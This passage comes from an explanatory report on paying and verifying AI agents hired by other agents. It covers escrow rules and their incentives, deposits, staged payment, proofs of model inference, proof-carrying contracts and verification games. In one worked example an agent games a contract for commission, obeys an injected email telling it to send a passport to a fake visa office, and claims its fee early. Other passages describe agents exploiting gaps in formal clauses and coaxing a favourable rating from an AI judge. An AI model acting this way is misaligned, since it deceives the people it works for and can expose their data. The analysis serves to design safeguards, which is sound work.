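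Most reported use of the standard so far has been in trials. CardZero, which makes wallets for AI agents, wrote in the *ERC-8183* thread that its version had been live since April 2026 on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. It described one complete run with real money, in five transactions, and advised users to keep less than 100 dollars in a wallet until an outside audit. Demsys ran its jobs with five test dollars each. Two jobs expired because a script had set a two-hour deadline, and an evaluator rejected another because it could not retrieve the files behind the hash. BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, a toolkit for building agents, includes an implementation that BNB Chain has deployed on its main network. Arc, another blockchain, has published a guided example for its test network. None of these four projects reports how much paid work has gone through the contracts.

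In CardZero's post, the evaluator uses automatic checks to test whether a file has the promised format or a web address returns the right kind of answer, and people handle everything else. A file with 9,500 invented labels would pass the format check.

### Other rules for silence

The default doesn't have to be a refund. In the same thread, the developer wjmelements argued for paying the provider unless someone objects, because disputes should be rare in a healthy market and a design should make the common case cheap. The table compares four rules for the retailer's job, assuming that the client has received whatever the provider made. Each cell gives the client's gain and then the provider's, in dollars, if nobody acts after the provider has finished or failed to start.

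| If nobody acts | After good work | After no work | Who is open to hold-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client gets a refund (ERC-8183) | 150, −60 | 0, 0 | The provider, once it has done the work |
| The provider gets the fee (optimistic settlement) | 50, 40 | −100, 100 | Whichever side can less afford a dispute |
| Both lose everything they locked up, including deposits of 100 each | −50, −160 | −200, −100 | Both |
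| The client gets a refund for the current stage, with five equal stages | 30, −12 | 0, 0 | The provider for one stage, and the client if it cannot do without the last one |

Hold-up means demanding better terms from the other side after it has spent money it can't recover. Under the refund rule, a client that controls the evaluator can offer to approve good work if the provider hands back 90 dollars on the side. The provider has already spent its 60 dollars, so it is better off accepting and keeping 10 dollars than refusing and getting nothing.

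**Optimistic settlement** reverses the burden by paying the provider unless the client disputes the work in time. An honest provider gets its money even if no one else acts, but a client that doesn't check in time has to pay even if the work is worthless. BNB Chain has built this rule on ERC-8183, with a contract as the job's evaluator. If the client disputes the work in time, a list of approved voters can reject it.

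Even when silence counts as approval, someone must send a transaction to complete it, and if nobody does so before the job's deadline, the client can claim a refund. A provider therefore needs to submit early enough for the whole dispute window to fit before the deadline. The lifecycle that BNB Chain publishes shows no way for a provider to be paid after a dispute. If enough voters reject the work, the client gets its money back, and if too few vote, the client gets it back at the deadline. The documentation mentions no deposit for raising a dispute, so a client that disputes good work appears to risk only its reputation.

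Matching deposits, as in the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, put a price on such disputes. Suppose each side puts up a deposit D, the loser's deposit goes to the winner, and the judge rules correctly with probability q. A client that disputes good work recovers its 100-dollar fee and takes the provider's deposit if the judge errs, and otherwise loses its own deposit. A false dispute doesn't pay if

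q × D ≥ (1 − q) × (100 + D)

A deposit of 12.50 dollars is enough if the judge is right 90 percent of the time. The required deposit rises to 200 dollars if the judge is right 60 percent of the time, and no deposit is large enough at 50 percent. So this arrangement works well for a failed test suite, but badly for a summary on which honest judges would split evenly.

Matching deposits also limit who can complain. If the provider has put down 500 dollars, the retailer has to put down another 500 to contest a 100-dollar job. A well-funded provider could offer an impressive deposit so that small clients can't match it.

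**Dual-deposit escrow**, which Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari proposed in 2018 for the sale of digital goods, uses deposits instead of a judge. In a simple version, both sides lock up money and recover it only if they agree on the outcome. This removes the client's incentive to stay silent after receiving good work. For example, the client gains 50 dollars by confirming the work and loses 50 by staying silent.

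A cheat can also exploit the threat of mutual loss. A provider that has done nothing can ask the client to confirm anyway. If the client agrees, it loses the 100-dollar fee but recovers its deposit, and if it refuses, it loses 200 dollars. Likewise, a client that has received good work can refuse to confirm until the provider gives up its fee. The side that can credibly commit to refusing wins, as with the extortion contracts in the previous section. An agent that simply crashes also destroys both deposits.

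**Payment in stages** reduces the amount at risk at any moment. If the retailer splits the job into five equal stages, the provider spends 12 dollars on each and earns 20. Under the refund rule, the provider can lose at most 12 dollars before it notices that the retailer isn't paying and stops.

ERC-8183 releases the whole fee at once, but *Extend voucher settlement functionality* (yongqjn, 2026) proposes paying in stages. The client signs a voucher for the total the provider has earned so far, say 40 dollars after two stages. When the provider presents the voucher, the contract pays that total minus what it has already paid. Because the totals are cumulative, the provider can skip a voucher and cash the next one, as long as it does so before the deadline.

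Stages also make it easier to change providers. Tomašev and colleagues want a client to be able to switch providers mid-task if performance drops. Under plain ERC-8183, the client would need the evaluator to reject the job, and the provider would get nothing for the work it had done. With vouchers, the provider keeps the money for finished stages and the contract refunds the rest.

Paying in stages protects the client only if each part is useful on its own. Suppose the retailer has paid 80 dollars for four stages, but the results are worthless without the fifth. The provider could then ask for far more than the remaining 20 dollars, because the finished job is worth 150 dollars to the retailer and a replacement provider would have to start again. It would be safer to order the stages so that the last one is the easiest to buy elsewhere.

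### Paying for each request

Small purchases often don't need escrow. For example, x402 is a payment protocol named after HTTP status code 402, which web servers can return to ask for payment. An agent requests data, the server replies with a price, the agent signs a payment, and a service called a facilitator puts the payment on the blockchain. The money goes straight to the seller rather than into a contract that would hold it until a verdict and could refund it.

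In the *ERC-8183* thread, Social Intel, which sells data about Instagram accounts, said it saw no need for escrow on its lookups, which cost less than 10 cents and take under a second. It thought ERC-8183 would suit clients who order large batches and want someone independent to check that every row is there and complete.

Network fees also make escrow expensive for small payments. Bakugo32 put the fee on Base at 1 to 5 cents per transaction, and CardZero's complete run took five transactions. At those rates, escrow would add 5 to 25 cents to a 10-cent lookup. Tomašev and colleagues expect delegation in general to have a similar floor, below which negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result cost more than the task is worth.

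With x402, the client usually pays first, so it risks losing the payment for one request. The retailer could buy its 10,000 labels this way at a cent each, check some as they arrive and stop when it finds a bad one. This only works if the retailer can recognise a bad label. Otherwise it will pay the full 100 dollars regardless of quality. A developer of AI evaluators complained in the *ERC-8183* thread that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work". The developer sells verification, but the complaint is fair, because x402 limits the loss from each bad answer without making bad answers easier to find.

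### When the provider hires someone else

Suppose the retailer's agent, A, hires B for 100 dollars, and B pays C 45 dollars to run the model over the reviews. B spends another 15 dollars on the code and the summary, so its total cost is still 60 dollars. A and B have one escrow contract, and B and C have another, so A can't claim C's deposit.

A can still get evidence about C's work. Whoever approves the work can sign an attestation, a statement of what they checked and concluded, and B can pass it to A. In ERC-8183, the evaluator can record a hash of such evidence along with its verdict, so A can confirm that the attestation matches the record and decide whether to trust the signer. If the signer was careless, A's only remedy is still against B. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that when bad work passes evaluation early in a chain, the client has a valid claim against the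 last provider, although the fault lies further back.

B can try to recover its loss from C, but only if its right to dispute C's work lasts long enough. Suppose both contracts use optimistic settlement, and B and C have each deposited 50 dollars.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | C submits its labels. B has two days to dispute them |
| 3 | B's window against C closes. C receives 45 dollars and gets its deposit back |
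| 4 | B submits the complete job. A has three days to dispute it |
| 6 | A discovers that C invented most of the labels, and disputes B's work |
| 7 | A's window against B closes |

If the judge rules for A, B loses its fee and its 50-dollar deposit. B has also paid C 45 dollars and spent 15 on its own part, so it ends up 110 dollars poorer. C keeps its 45 dollars. If B's window to challenge C had still been open, B could have recovered the 45 dollars and collected C's 50-dollar deposit, cutting its loss to 15 dollars.

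To avoid this, B's window against C has to stay open until after A's window against B has closed. If C delivers at time t_C and B at time t_B, and their clients' dispute windows last d_C and d_B, B needs

t_C + d_C ≥ t_B + d_B + r

where r is the time B needs to pass a complaint on. With one day for r, the window against C has to last at least 4 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 7 days instead of two. C would then wait a week for its money, with its deposit locked up all the while. If C had hired a fourth agent, that agent's window would have to stay open even longer, although it delivered first. The smallest jobs at the bottom of a chain therefore wait longest for payment.

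Plain ERC-8183 has no dispute window after approval, so B bears the risk from the moment its evaluator approves C's work. B could ask for a late deadline and have the evaluator withhold approval until A has paid. This shifts the risk to C, which gets nothing if the evaluator then misses the deadline.

Even if the windows nest properly, B may not recover its loss, because the two contracts may have different judges. The judge in A's contract with B may find the labels unacceptable, while the judge in B's contract with C finds that C did what it promised. B would then lose its fee and deposit to A and its dispute deposit to C. B can reduce this risk by copying A's requirements into its contract with C and naming the same judge in both contracts, if C accepts the judge A chose.

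## Obligations whose fulfilment can be proved

Some obligations need no evaluator because a program can check their fulfilment before payment. The parties agree in advance on a condition and a program that accepts or rejects evidence for it. The program must almost never accept evidence for work that fails the condition, and running it must cost far less than doing the work. A smart contract that can run such a program will pay an honest provider even if no one else responds.

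### Selling a string that passes a test

The simplest obligation of this kind is to deliver a string that passes a public test. Suppose a client has lost a long password but still has its hash, Y, computed with the standard function SHA-256. Anyone can compute the hash of a guess in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from Y to the password. The client locks a fee in what is called a hash-locked payment. The provider can collect the fee by publishing a string x with SHA-256(x) = Y, along with its own signature. If it hasn't done so by a deadline, the client can take the fee back.

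Most buyers don't know the hash of what they want, and anyone watching the blockchain can read the published string. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way round both problems in 2011. In 2016 he used it to buy the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin, a sale he describes in Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016). It works as follows:

1. The buyer writes a program that accepts only a correct solution. The buyer doesn't need to know how to find one.
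2. The seller encrypts the solution with a random key k and computes Y = SHA-256(k).
3. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted solution, Y, and a zero-knowledge proof that the key with hash Y decrypts the message to something the buyer's program accepts. A zero-knowledge proof convinces its reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing more, so the buyer learns neither the key nor the solution.
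4. The buyer checks the proof and locks the money in a hash-locked payment for Y.
5. The seller publishes k to collect the money, and the buyer uses k to decrypt the solution. If the seller doesn't publish k within about a day, the buyer can reclaim the money.

Everyone else sees only k, which is useless without the encrypted message. The blockchain checks one hash and one signature, no matter how long the buyer's program is. In the Sudoku sale, producing the proof took about 20 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took a few milliseconds.

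Setting up the proof system required secret random values, which Maxwell had the buyer generate. Campanelli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a dishonest buyer could rig this setup and learn part of the solution without paying, so the seller has to check the setup first.

FairSwap, which Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust published in 2018, avoids the zero-knowledge proof. The seller sends the encrypted file and commits to every step of the test, the buyer pays into a smart contract, and the seller reveals the key. If the decrypted file fails the test, the buyer can submit to the contract one step that the seller got wrong. The contract checks only that step and refunds the money. This takes much less computation, but the buyer has to complain before a deadline, so one side, here the seller, again benefits if the other does nothing.

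Either method would work for the code in the retailer's job, with the agreed test suite as the test. With either, the client can't read the code until the provider can collect the fee, whereas under ERC-8183 a client can receive the files and then wait for its refund.

The Bitcoin Core announcement also describes Paypub, a 2014 protocol by Peter Todd for goods that only a person can assess. The buyer inspects a random part of the data before paying for the rest. The retailer could inspect 100 labels this way, but labels from a cheaper model may look just as good.

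### Proving that a model ran

The retailer can't tell whether the right model produced the labels without repeating the run. A succinct proof of the computation makes the repetition unnecessary. It is short and quick to check compared with the computation itself, and it establishes that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, F the exact procedure for running the model, W the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), x the input and r the random seed. Beforehand, the provider or the model's developer publishes a commitment to W, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights. A zero-knowledge version of the proof can also keep the weights or the input secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe how a smart contract can check such a proof and release the payment if it is valid.

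Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it, because a random test exposes errors. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, A and B. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes 75 million. If one entry of C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to every step of a model's run. The prover commits to all the intermediate values before learning which random tests they must pass.

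Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, early 2025) estimated that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving one pass through a network with 125 million parameters took more than a minute.

Two systems from November 2026 need far less computation. Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved runs of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion. The table compares them with zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured on Llama-2-7B. Speeds are for a single GPU, and a token is a word or part of a word.

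| System | Speed of proving | Cost compared with an ordinary run | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Not reported | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | 72 to 94 times | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Sable, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one processor core |

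VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model that FlashProve used, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The best overhead has therefore fallen from around 10,000 times to below 100 in less than two years, although the studies use different baselines. Most systems remain slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found only two published systems that report a baseline, with slowdowns between 24 and about 1,000 times.

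The cost of proving the retailer's job depends on the model. If each review and its instructions total 200 tokens, the whole job is 2 million tokens. Solberg estimates that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so the proof would cost about 31 dollars and take 12 or 13 hours on one GPU. Running the model would use about 60 cents of computing. Paying for the proof would cut the provider's profit from 40 dollars to 9. If a larger model used 20 dollars of computing, a proof at 50 times that cost would come to 1,000 dollars, ten times the fee.

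But the retailer doesn't need a proof for every label. The provider can commit to all 10,000 labels, then prove only the labels for 100 reviews chosen by a random draw that neither side controls. This cuts the cost of proof from 31 dollars to 31 cents. A provider that invented 5 percent of the labels would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, chance of being caught. One that invented just ten labels would save at most a few cents and face a 9.5 percent chance of losing its 100-dollar fee. The risk of losing the fee is enough to deter both frauds, so this part of the job needs no deposit.

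The proofs from the two fast systems are too large for a smart contract to check directly, so an evaluator would have to check them on an ordinary computer and sign the result. The retailer would still depend on that signature, but anyone with the proof could expose a lie by repeating the check. Solberg plans to replace the large proof with a smaller one showing that the checking program accepted it, and has built part of this.

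### The function that the proof covers

A proof of a model run applies to one exact function, which is rarely the one companies serve. Ordinary runs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the result can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

The replacement behaves slightly differently. On a standard collection of English text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the usual version ranked the same next token highest at 86.3 percent of positions. These differences add up over a long reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs matched the top choices of FlashProve's version at every token. An honest provider that ran the usual version would therefore fail an exact check. The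 retailer's contract has to name the whole-number version, and the retailer has to accept its quality. Solberg gives some reason to accept it, reporting that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

The contract also has to define a complete answer. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider cut short, and doesn't check random sampling. Sable's proofs cover both the stopping rule and sampling from an agreed seed, but they leak information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the model. The leak doesn't matter to the retailer, whose contract names an open model, but a company with a secret model couldn't use Sable in this form.

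### Hardware that signs the result

Attestation by trusted hardware takes much less computation. Some processors can run a program in an area isolated from the rest of the machine, called a trusted execution environment. The chip records a hash of the program and signs a statement that this program produced this output, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A smart contract can then check the signature and pay. Allen and colleagues call this highly efficient, but suitable only where the parties are willing to trust the hardware and its operators.

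The retailer would have to trust that the manufacturer protects its keys and designed the isolation correctly. The provider could also tamper with the machine, which is in its own building. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge results for every client that accepts that key. Breaking one machine is therefore worth the combined value of all those clients' jobs, which could be far more than the retailer's 100 dollars.

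*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another method that needs little computation. The provider commits to the activations (the values inside the network during the run) and then reveals a few at random. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4. The method's security depends on the assumption that models which behave differently also have recognisably different activations. This is a weaker basis than a cryptographic proof has, and a provider would have an incentive to look for a cheap model that violates the assumption.

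### Contracts that demand a proof for every action

Proofs can also constrain an agent while it works. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose requiring an agent to prove, before each action, that the action will comply with the contract. This is meant to prevent breaches, because compensation cannot undo some kinds of harm, such as the disclosure of a passport.

Their running example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

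- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros to bookings, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a goal, which is a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. A separate 300 euros sits in escrow, and the agency receives it as payment once its agent proves that the goal has been met. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

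The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and the passport and controls the agent's only connection to the outside world. To use a tool, the agent submits the call with a proof. The Airlock itself determines what the proof must establish, and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent only gets an error message, as a programmer does when code fails to compile.

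What the agent must prove follows from the clauses and from a model of the tool. Let s be the state of the task, such as the money committed and the messages sent, and let C(s) mean that s satisfies the clauses. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, either during the call or at its end. The agent sees only part of the state. For every state s that is consistent with what it sees and satisfies the clauses, it must prove that

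- D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and
- C(s′) is true for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) is true.

The second condition requires that no possible outcome of the call breaks the contract. The first rules out calls for which the model allows no outcome. Such a call would automatically meet the second condition, so without the first, the agent could make it with no guarantee about its effects.

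For a hotel booking, checking these conditions takes only simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed 900 euros, it can book another night for up to 1,100 euros at a hotel with a rating of 7 or more. At 1,101 euros the statement is false, so no valid proof exists. Within the total, the agent can divide the budget as it likes. An ordinary permission system might instead cap each booking at 650 euros to stay within the total, which would have blocked the 900-euro booking unnecessarily.

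Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a session in which the agent tries to cheat. It first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet. It requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. It books the Aurora instead, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a fake visa office. It tries to obey, but it can't prove that the recipient is the consulate. It then tries to claim its fee, but fails because the visa is still pending. The Airlock blocks these attempts without detecting the agency's motive or recognising the email as an attack.

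### What is guaranteed, and on what assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first is that the clauses hold at every instant from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The second is that the contract pays the agency only if the goal holds, refunds the family only on one of the agreed grounds, and, if it has a deadline, begins either the payment or the refund by then.

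The family therefore can't withhold the fee by staying silent, as a client can under ERC-8183. The agency still bears one large risk under the contract, because it loses the 300 euros if the consulate refuses the visa, even if its agent made every booking correctly. The guarantees also don't ensure that the agent makes progress or that the payment service completes a transfer that has begun.

Both guarantees depend on assumptions, which the table lists with an example of how each could fail for the family.

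| Assumption | What it requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets through a false proof that the total stays below 2,000 euros |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes everything the tool can do to the state | The booking tool adds a fee that its model leaves out |
| Start and control | The contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and the Airlock's own steps keep them satisfied | The contract starts with 2,500 euros already committed |
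| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes the passport's recipient after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded maximum |
| Adequacy | If the clauses and goal hold in the records, the family has what it wanted in the world | The clauses omit something the family needs |
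| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | The agent finds another connection and cancels a booking |

The first four assumptions guarantee that the records satisfy the clauses. Fidelity and adequacy extend this guarantee from the records to the world, and isolation makes it hold for every agent, including a malicious one. No assumption concerns the agent's intentions, so the parties can examine the system once and then use it with agents they know nothing about.

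The parties still have to trust the hardware, because each side uses remote attestation to confirm that the right version of the Airlock is running. They also have to trust that the hotel and the payment service behave as their models describe. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest packaging common tools, such as payments and bookings, with their models and proofs, so that the parties don't have to repeat this work for every contract.

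### Why this is becoming practical

Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their framework in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and published the code. In their example session, each proof is a single short line that mostly tells Lean to work through the possible cases itself, though harder clauses would need longer proofs.

Until recently, schemes that require formal proofs were unattractive, especially for small tasks such as booking a hotel, because writing the proofs took scarce experts a long time. Language models can now write many of these proofs. Even an unreliable model can be useful, because the checker rejects wrong proofs and the agent can try again. The agent can also buy proofs from a stranger. The provider pays for finding the proof, while the client needs only a small checker that takes little compute to run.

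Someone must still write the clauses, the goal and the models of the tools. Language models can help with this too, but no checker can verify that the result matches what the parties wanted.

### When the condition is wrong

Tests are the simplest example of the problem. Suppose the test suite for the retailer's code contains 20 reviews with their correct labels. A program that stores those 20 answers and returns "neutral" for everything else would pass every test but be useless on other reviews. The retailer can make this harder by keeping some tests secret until the provider has submitted its code, but the code can still fail in situations the tests don't cover.

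A proof can cover every possible input, which rules out the stored answers, but the condition being proved may still be badly written. Suppose the code must also sort the reviews by date, and the contract requires only that the output be in date order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, and the provider could supply a valid proof that it does. The condition should also have required the output to contain the same reviews as the input. Such an omission is much harder to spot when the condition takes up several pages of formal definitions instead of a single sentence.

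FlashProve has a similar gap. Its developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is secure, but the protocol exists as a paper, a Lean description and the code that runs. Help Net Security reports that the developers don't guarantee that all three agree, and someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check.

The travel contract also leaves room for abuse. Its goal requires a hotel for each night, but doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city or the rooms to be large enough for the family. No clause requires a good price either. The agency could choose partner hotels with ratings of exactly 7 and spend the whole 2,000 euros to maximise its commission, and all its proofs would still be valid.

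Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this under the heading of adequacy. If the parties formally describe what they want from the world, they may be able to prove that the clauses achieve it, but they must still judge whether the description captures their intention. An agent that looks for the most profitable action within the clauses will tend to find cases where the description and the intention differ. Adding clauses helps, but the parties cannot foresee everything.

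Some requirements, such as whether a hotel suits a family, cannot be defined formally. The travel contract therefore appoints an "expert", a particular AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. By signing, both parties agree to treat its ratings as true. A human reviewer could play the same role. For each booking, the agent has to prove that the recorded rating is at least 7, but nobody has to prove that the rating is right.

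The retailer could handle its summary in the same way, by appointing a model to score the summary's fairness and making a score of 7 part of the goal. The provider would then get paid for a summary that the model rates highly, whether or not it is fair. No proof in the contract addresses how often such AI judges are right.

The contract must also control what the expert sees. The Airlock reuses a rating only for the same hotel and the same evidence, which stops the agent from asking again until it gets a favourable rating. But if the agent can choose the photos, it can get a new rating by submitting a more flattering set. The family would need a clause that specifies where the photos and reviews come from, and even then a hotel could post favourable reviews of itself.

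## Verification games that settle a dispute by re-running one step

A proof for every label would cost the retailer's provider about 31 dollars, even if nobody doubted any of them. A verification game avoids that expense unless a dispute arises. The provider posts its result without a proof. If a challenger disagrees, the two narrow the disagreement to one small step of the computation, and a referee with very little computing power re-runs that step to see who was right.

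### Finding the first wrong step

Suppose a program takes t steps. Let sᵢ be its state after step i, meaning everything in its memory at that point. A fixed rule δ turns each state into the next:

sᵢ = δ(sᵢ₋₁)

Both sides agree on s₀, which holds the input. If they disagree on the final state sₜ, there must be a step e where they agree on the state before it, sₑ₋₁, and disagree on the state after it, sₑ. The game finds such a step, and the referee computes δ(sₑ₋₁) to settle who is right.

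For example, suppose a program adds up the star ratings of eight reviews: 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2. The provider reports a total of 29, and a challenger says it should be 26. Their running totals are as follows.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 4 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 29 |
| Challenger | 4 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 26 |

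The two sides first compare their totals after step 4. Both have 12, so the error comes later. After step 6 they have 23 and 20, so the error is in step 5 or 6. After step 5 both have 15, so it is in step 6. The sixth rating is 5, so the referee adds 15 and 5, gets 20, and rules for the challenger. The referee has done one addition instead of eight. The saving grows quickly with the length of the program because each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion steps.

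The provider could also lie about the intermediate totals, but that would only change which step the search ends on. Throughout the search, the two sides agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. Once the stretch is a single step long, the honest side's answer is what δ produces from the agreed state, so the referee upholds it.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, turned this idea into a working system called Quin, which could handle ordinary Windows programs. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers and acts as the referee when they disagree. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know which. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the arrangement its name. Van den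 Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014), in *VerSum*, applied refereed delegation to computations over the whole Bitcoin ledger, which take hours on a powerful machine.

### TrueBit's protocol

In these early systems, the client chose the servers and refereed their disputes. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) independently rediscovered the search and, in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed TrueBit, a version for strangers. In TrueBit, the Ethereum network referees disputes, and anyone can challenge a result.

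A program's state can fill gigabytes, far too much to post on a blockchain, so the provider posts a Merkle root instead. To compute the root, the provider cuts the state into small pieces and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any piece would change the root. To show later that a piece was part of the state, the provider sends it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the root from them. If the state has a billion pieces, this takes 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

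A dispute then goes as follows:

1. The provider divides the disputed stretch of the computation into c equal parts and posts the Merkle root of the state at the end of each part.
2. The challenger compares these roots with its own run and names the first one it disputes.
3. The referee checks that the provider posted c roots and that the challenger named one of them. It computes nothing else at this stage.
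4. The part that ends at the disputed root becomes the new disputed stretch. The players repeat the first three moves until the stretch is one step long.
5. The provider reveals the few pieces of memory that this step uses, before and after the step, with the hashes that tie them to the posted roots. The referee checks the hashes and re-runs the step.

A player that misses the deadline for a move loses the game.

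Each round divides the length of the stretch by c, so the number of rounds is

log t / log c

If the program took 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the provider posts 16 roots per round, the disputed stretch shrinks from 2⁴⁰ steps to 2³⁶, then to 2³², until it reaches a single step after 40 / 4 = 10 rounds. The provider posts 160 hashes in total, about 5 kilobytes. With two roots per round, the game would take 40 rounds. With 1,024, it would take only four, but the provider would post 131 kilobytes. More rounds make the game longer because each player needs time to respond. If each move has a one-hour deadline, ten rounds can take up to 20 hours, and 40 rounds can take up to 80 hours.

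In this version, only the provider posts states. A challenger that objects to a correct result will lose, because the search ends at a step that the provider ran correctly, whichever root the challenger names.

Some computations allow a shorter game. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of multiplying two matrices, where each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. Suppose the row is (2, 1, 3) and the column is (4, 5, 2). The entry should be 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 19, but the provider has written 21. The challenger names the entry and posts the running totals 0, 8, 13 and 19. The referee checks that they start at 0 and don't end at 21. The provider must then point to a running total that is wrong. All of them are correct, so whichever one it picks, the referee confirms it with one multiplication and one addition, and the provider loses.

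Suppose the provider had correctly written 19, and the challenger claimed 20 with the running totals 0, 8, 14, 20. The provider would win by pointing to the 14, because 8 + 1 × 5 is 13. The same game works for two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, whose product takes 125 billion multiplications. The challenger would post 5,001 totals, and the referee would still do only one multiplication.

### What has to hold

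The referee's last calculation settles the dispute correctly only if several conditions hold:

- Both sides agree on the program, including its version and settings. If the retailer's contract merely said "a Llama model", two honest parties could run different ones.
- Both sides agree on the input. The retailer can ensure this by recording a Merkle root of the 10,000 reviews in the contract.
- Every step is deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same next state. A program that uses random numbers has to generate them from an agreed seed.
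- Challengers can get the data. If the provider posts a hash of its labels but keeps the labels to itself, nobody can tell whether they are wrong.
- The referee works. It has to re-run the last step correctly and accept each side's moves on time. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that nobody can keep a player's moves off the blockchain, and warn that the network could otherwise accept false results.
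- At least one honest challenger re-runs the computation, and it has enough money for the deposit and enough time to play.

A provider with a correct result can defend it alone, as long as it stays online, but catching a false result requires an honest challenger. Arun and colleagues, whose Verde system applies refereed delegation to AI models, note that if every provider lies, the procedure still exposes all but one of them, and the referee then accepts the remaining provider's wrong answer.

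Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assumed that one server would be honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider this unrealistic in a system open to anyone, since few people will keep re-running other people's computations without pay. TrueBit therefore plants occasional errors and pays people to find them.

### Why this is not a vote

A client could also give the job to several providers and accept the most common answer. Suppose it hires five, each with an independent 30 percent chance of being dishonest, and the dishonest ones all give the same false answer. A majority vote fails if at least three are dishonest, a 16 percent chance, while the verification game fails only if all five are, a 0.2 percent chance. Van den Hooff and colleagues point out that a majority isn't enough, because the client should get the correct result even if all the servers disagree. These figures assume the providers are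 independent, but if all five rent machines in the same data centre, one break-in could defeat both the vote and the game.

The game that Tomašev and colleagues propose is a vote, because it rewards agents for siding with the majority. They name TrueBit as its inspiration, but TrueBit's dispute procedure doesn't count votes. TrueBit's designers say it works by unanimous consensus, because a result stands only if nobody successfully objects. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) explains the term similarly, saying that one honest person is enough to expose an error.

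Suppose four agents have approved invented labels and a fifth has found the fraud. If the agents vote and the majority shares the reward, the fifth does best to approve the labels too. In a verification game, it can challenge the provider and win, no matter how many others have approved. However, voting can produce an answer to any question, including whether a summary is fair, while a verification game needs a step that the referee can re-run.

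TrueBit depends on a majority only to rule on the last step. The referee is a network of computers that must agree on that step's outcome, so an attacker who controlled most of the network could falsify the ruling. But the step is tiny and its inputs are public, so anyone can check the ruling.

### How rollups use the game

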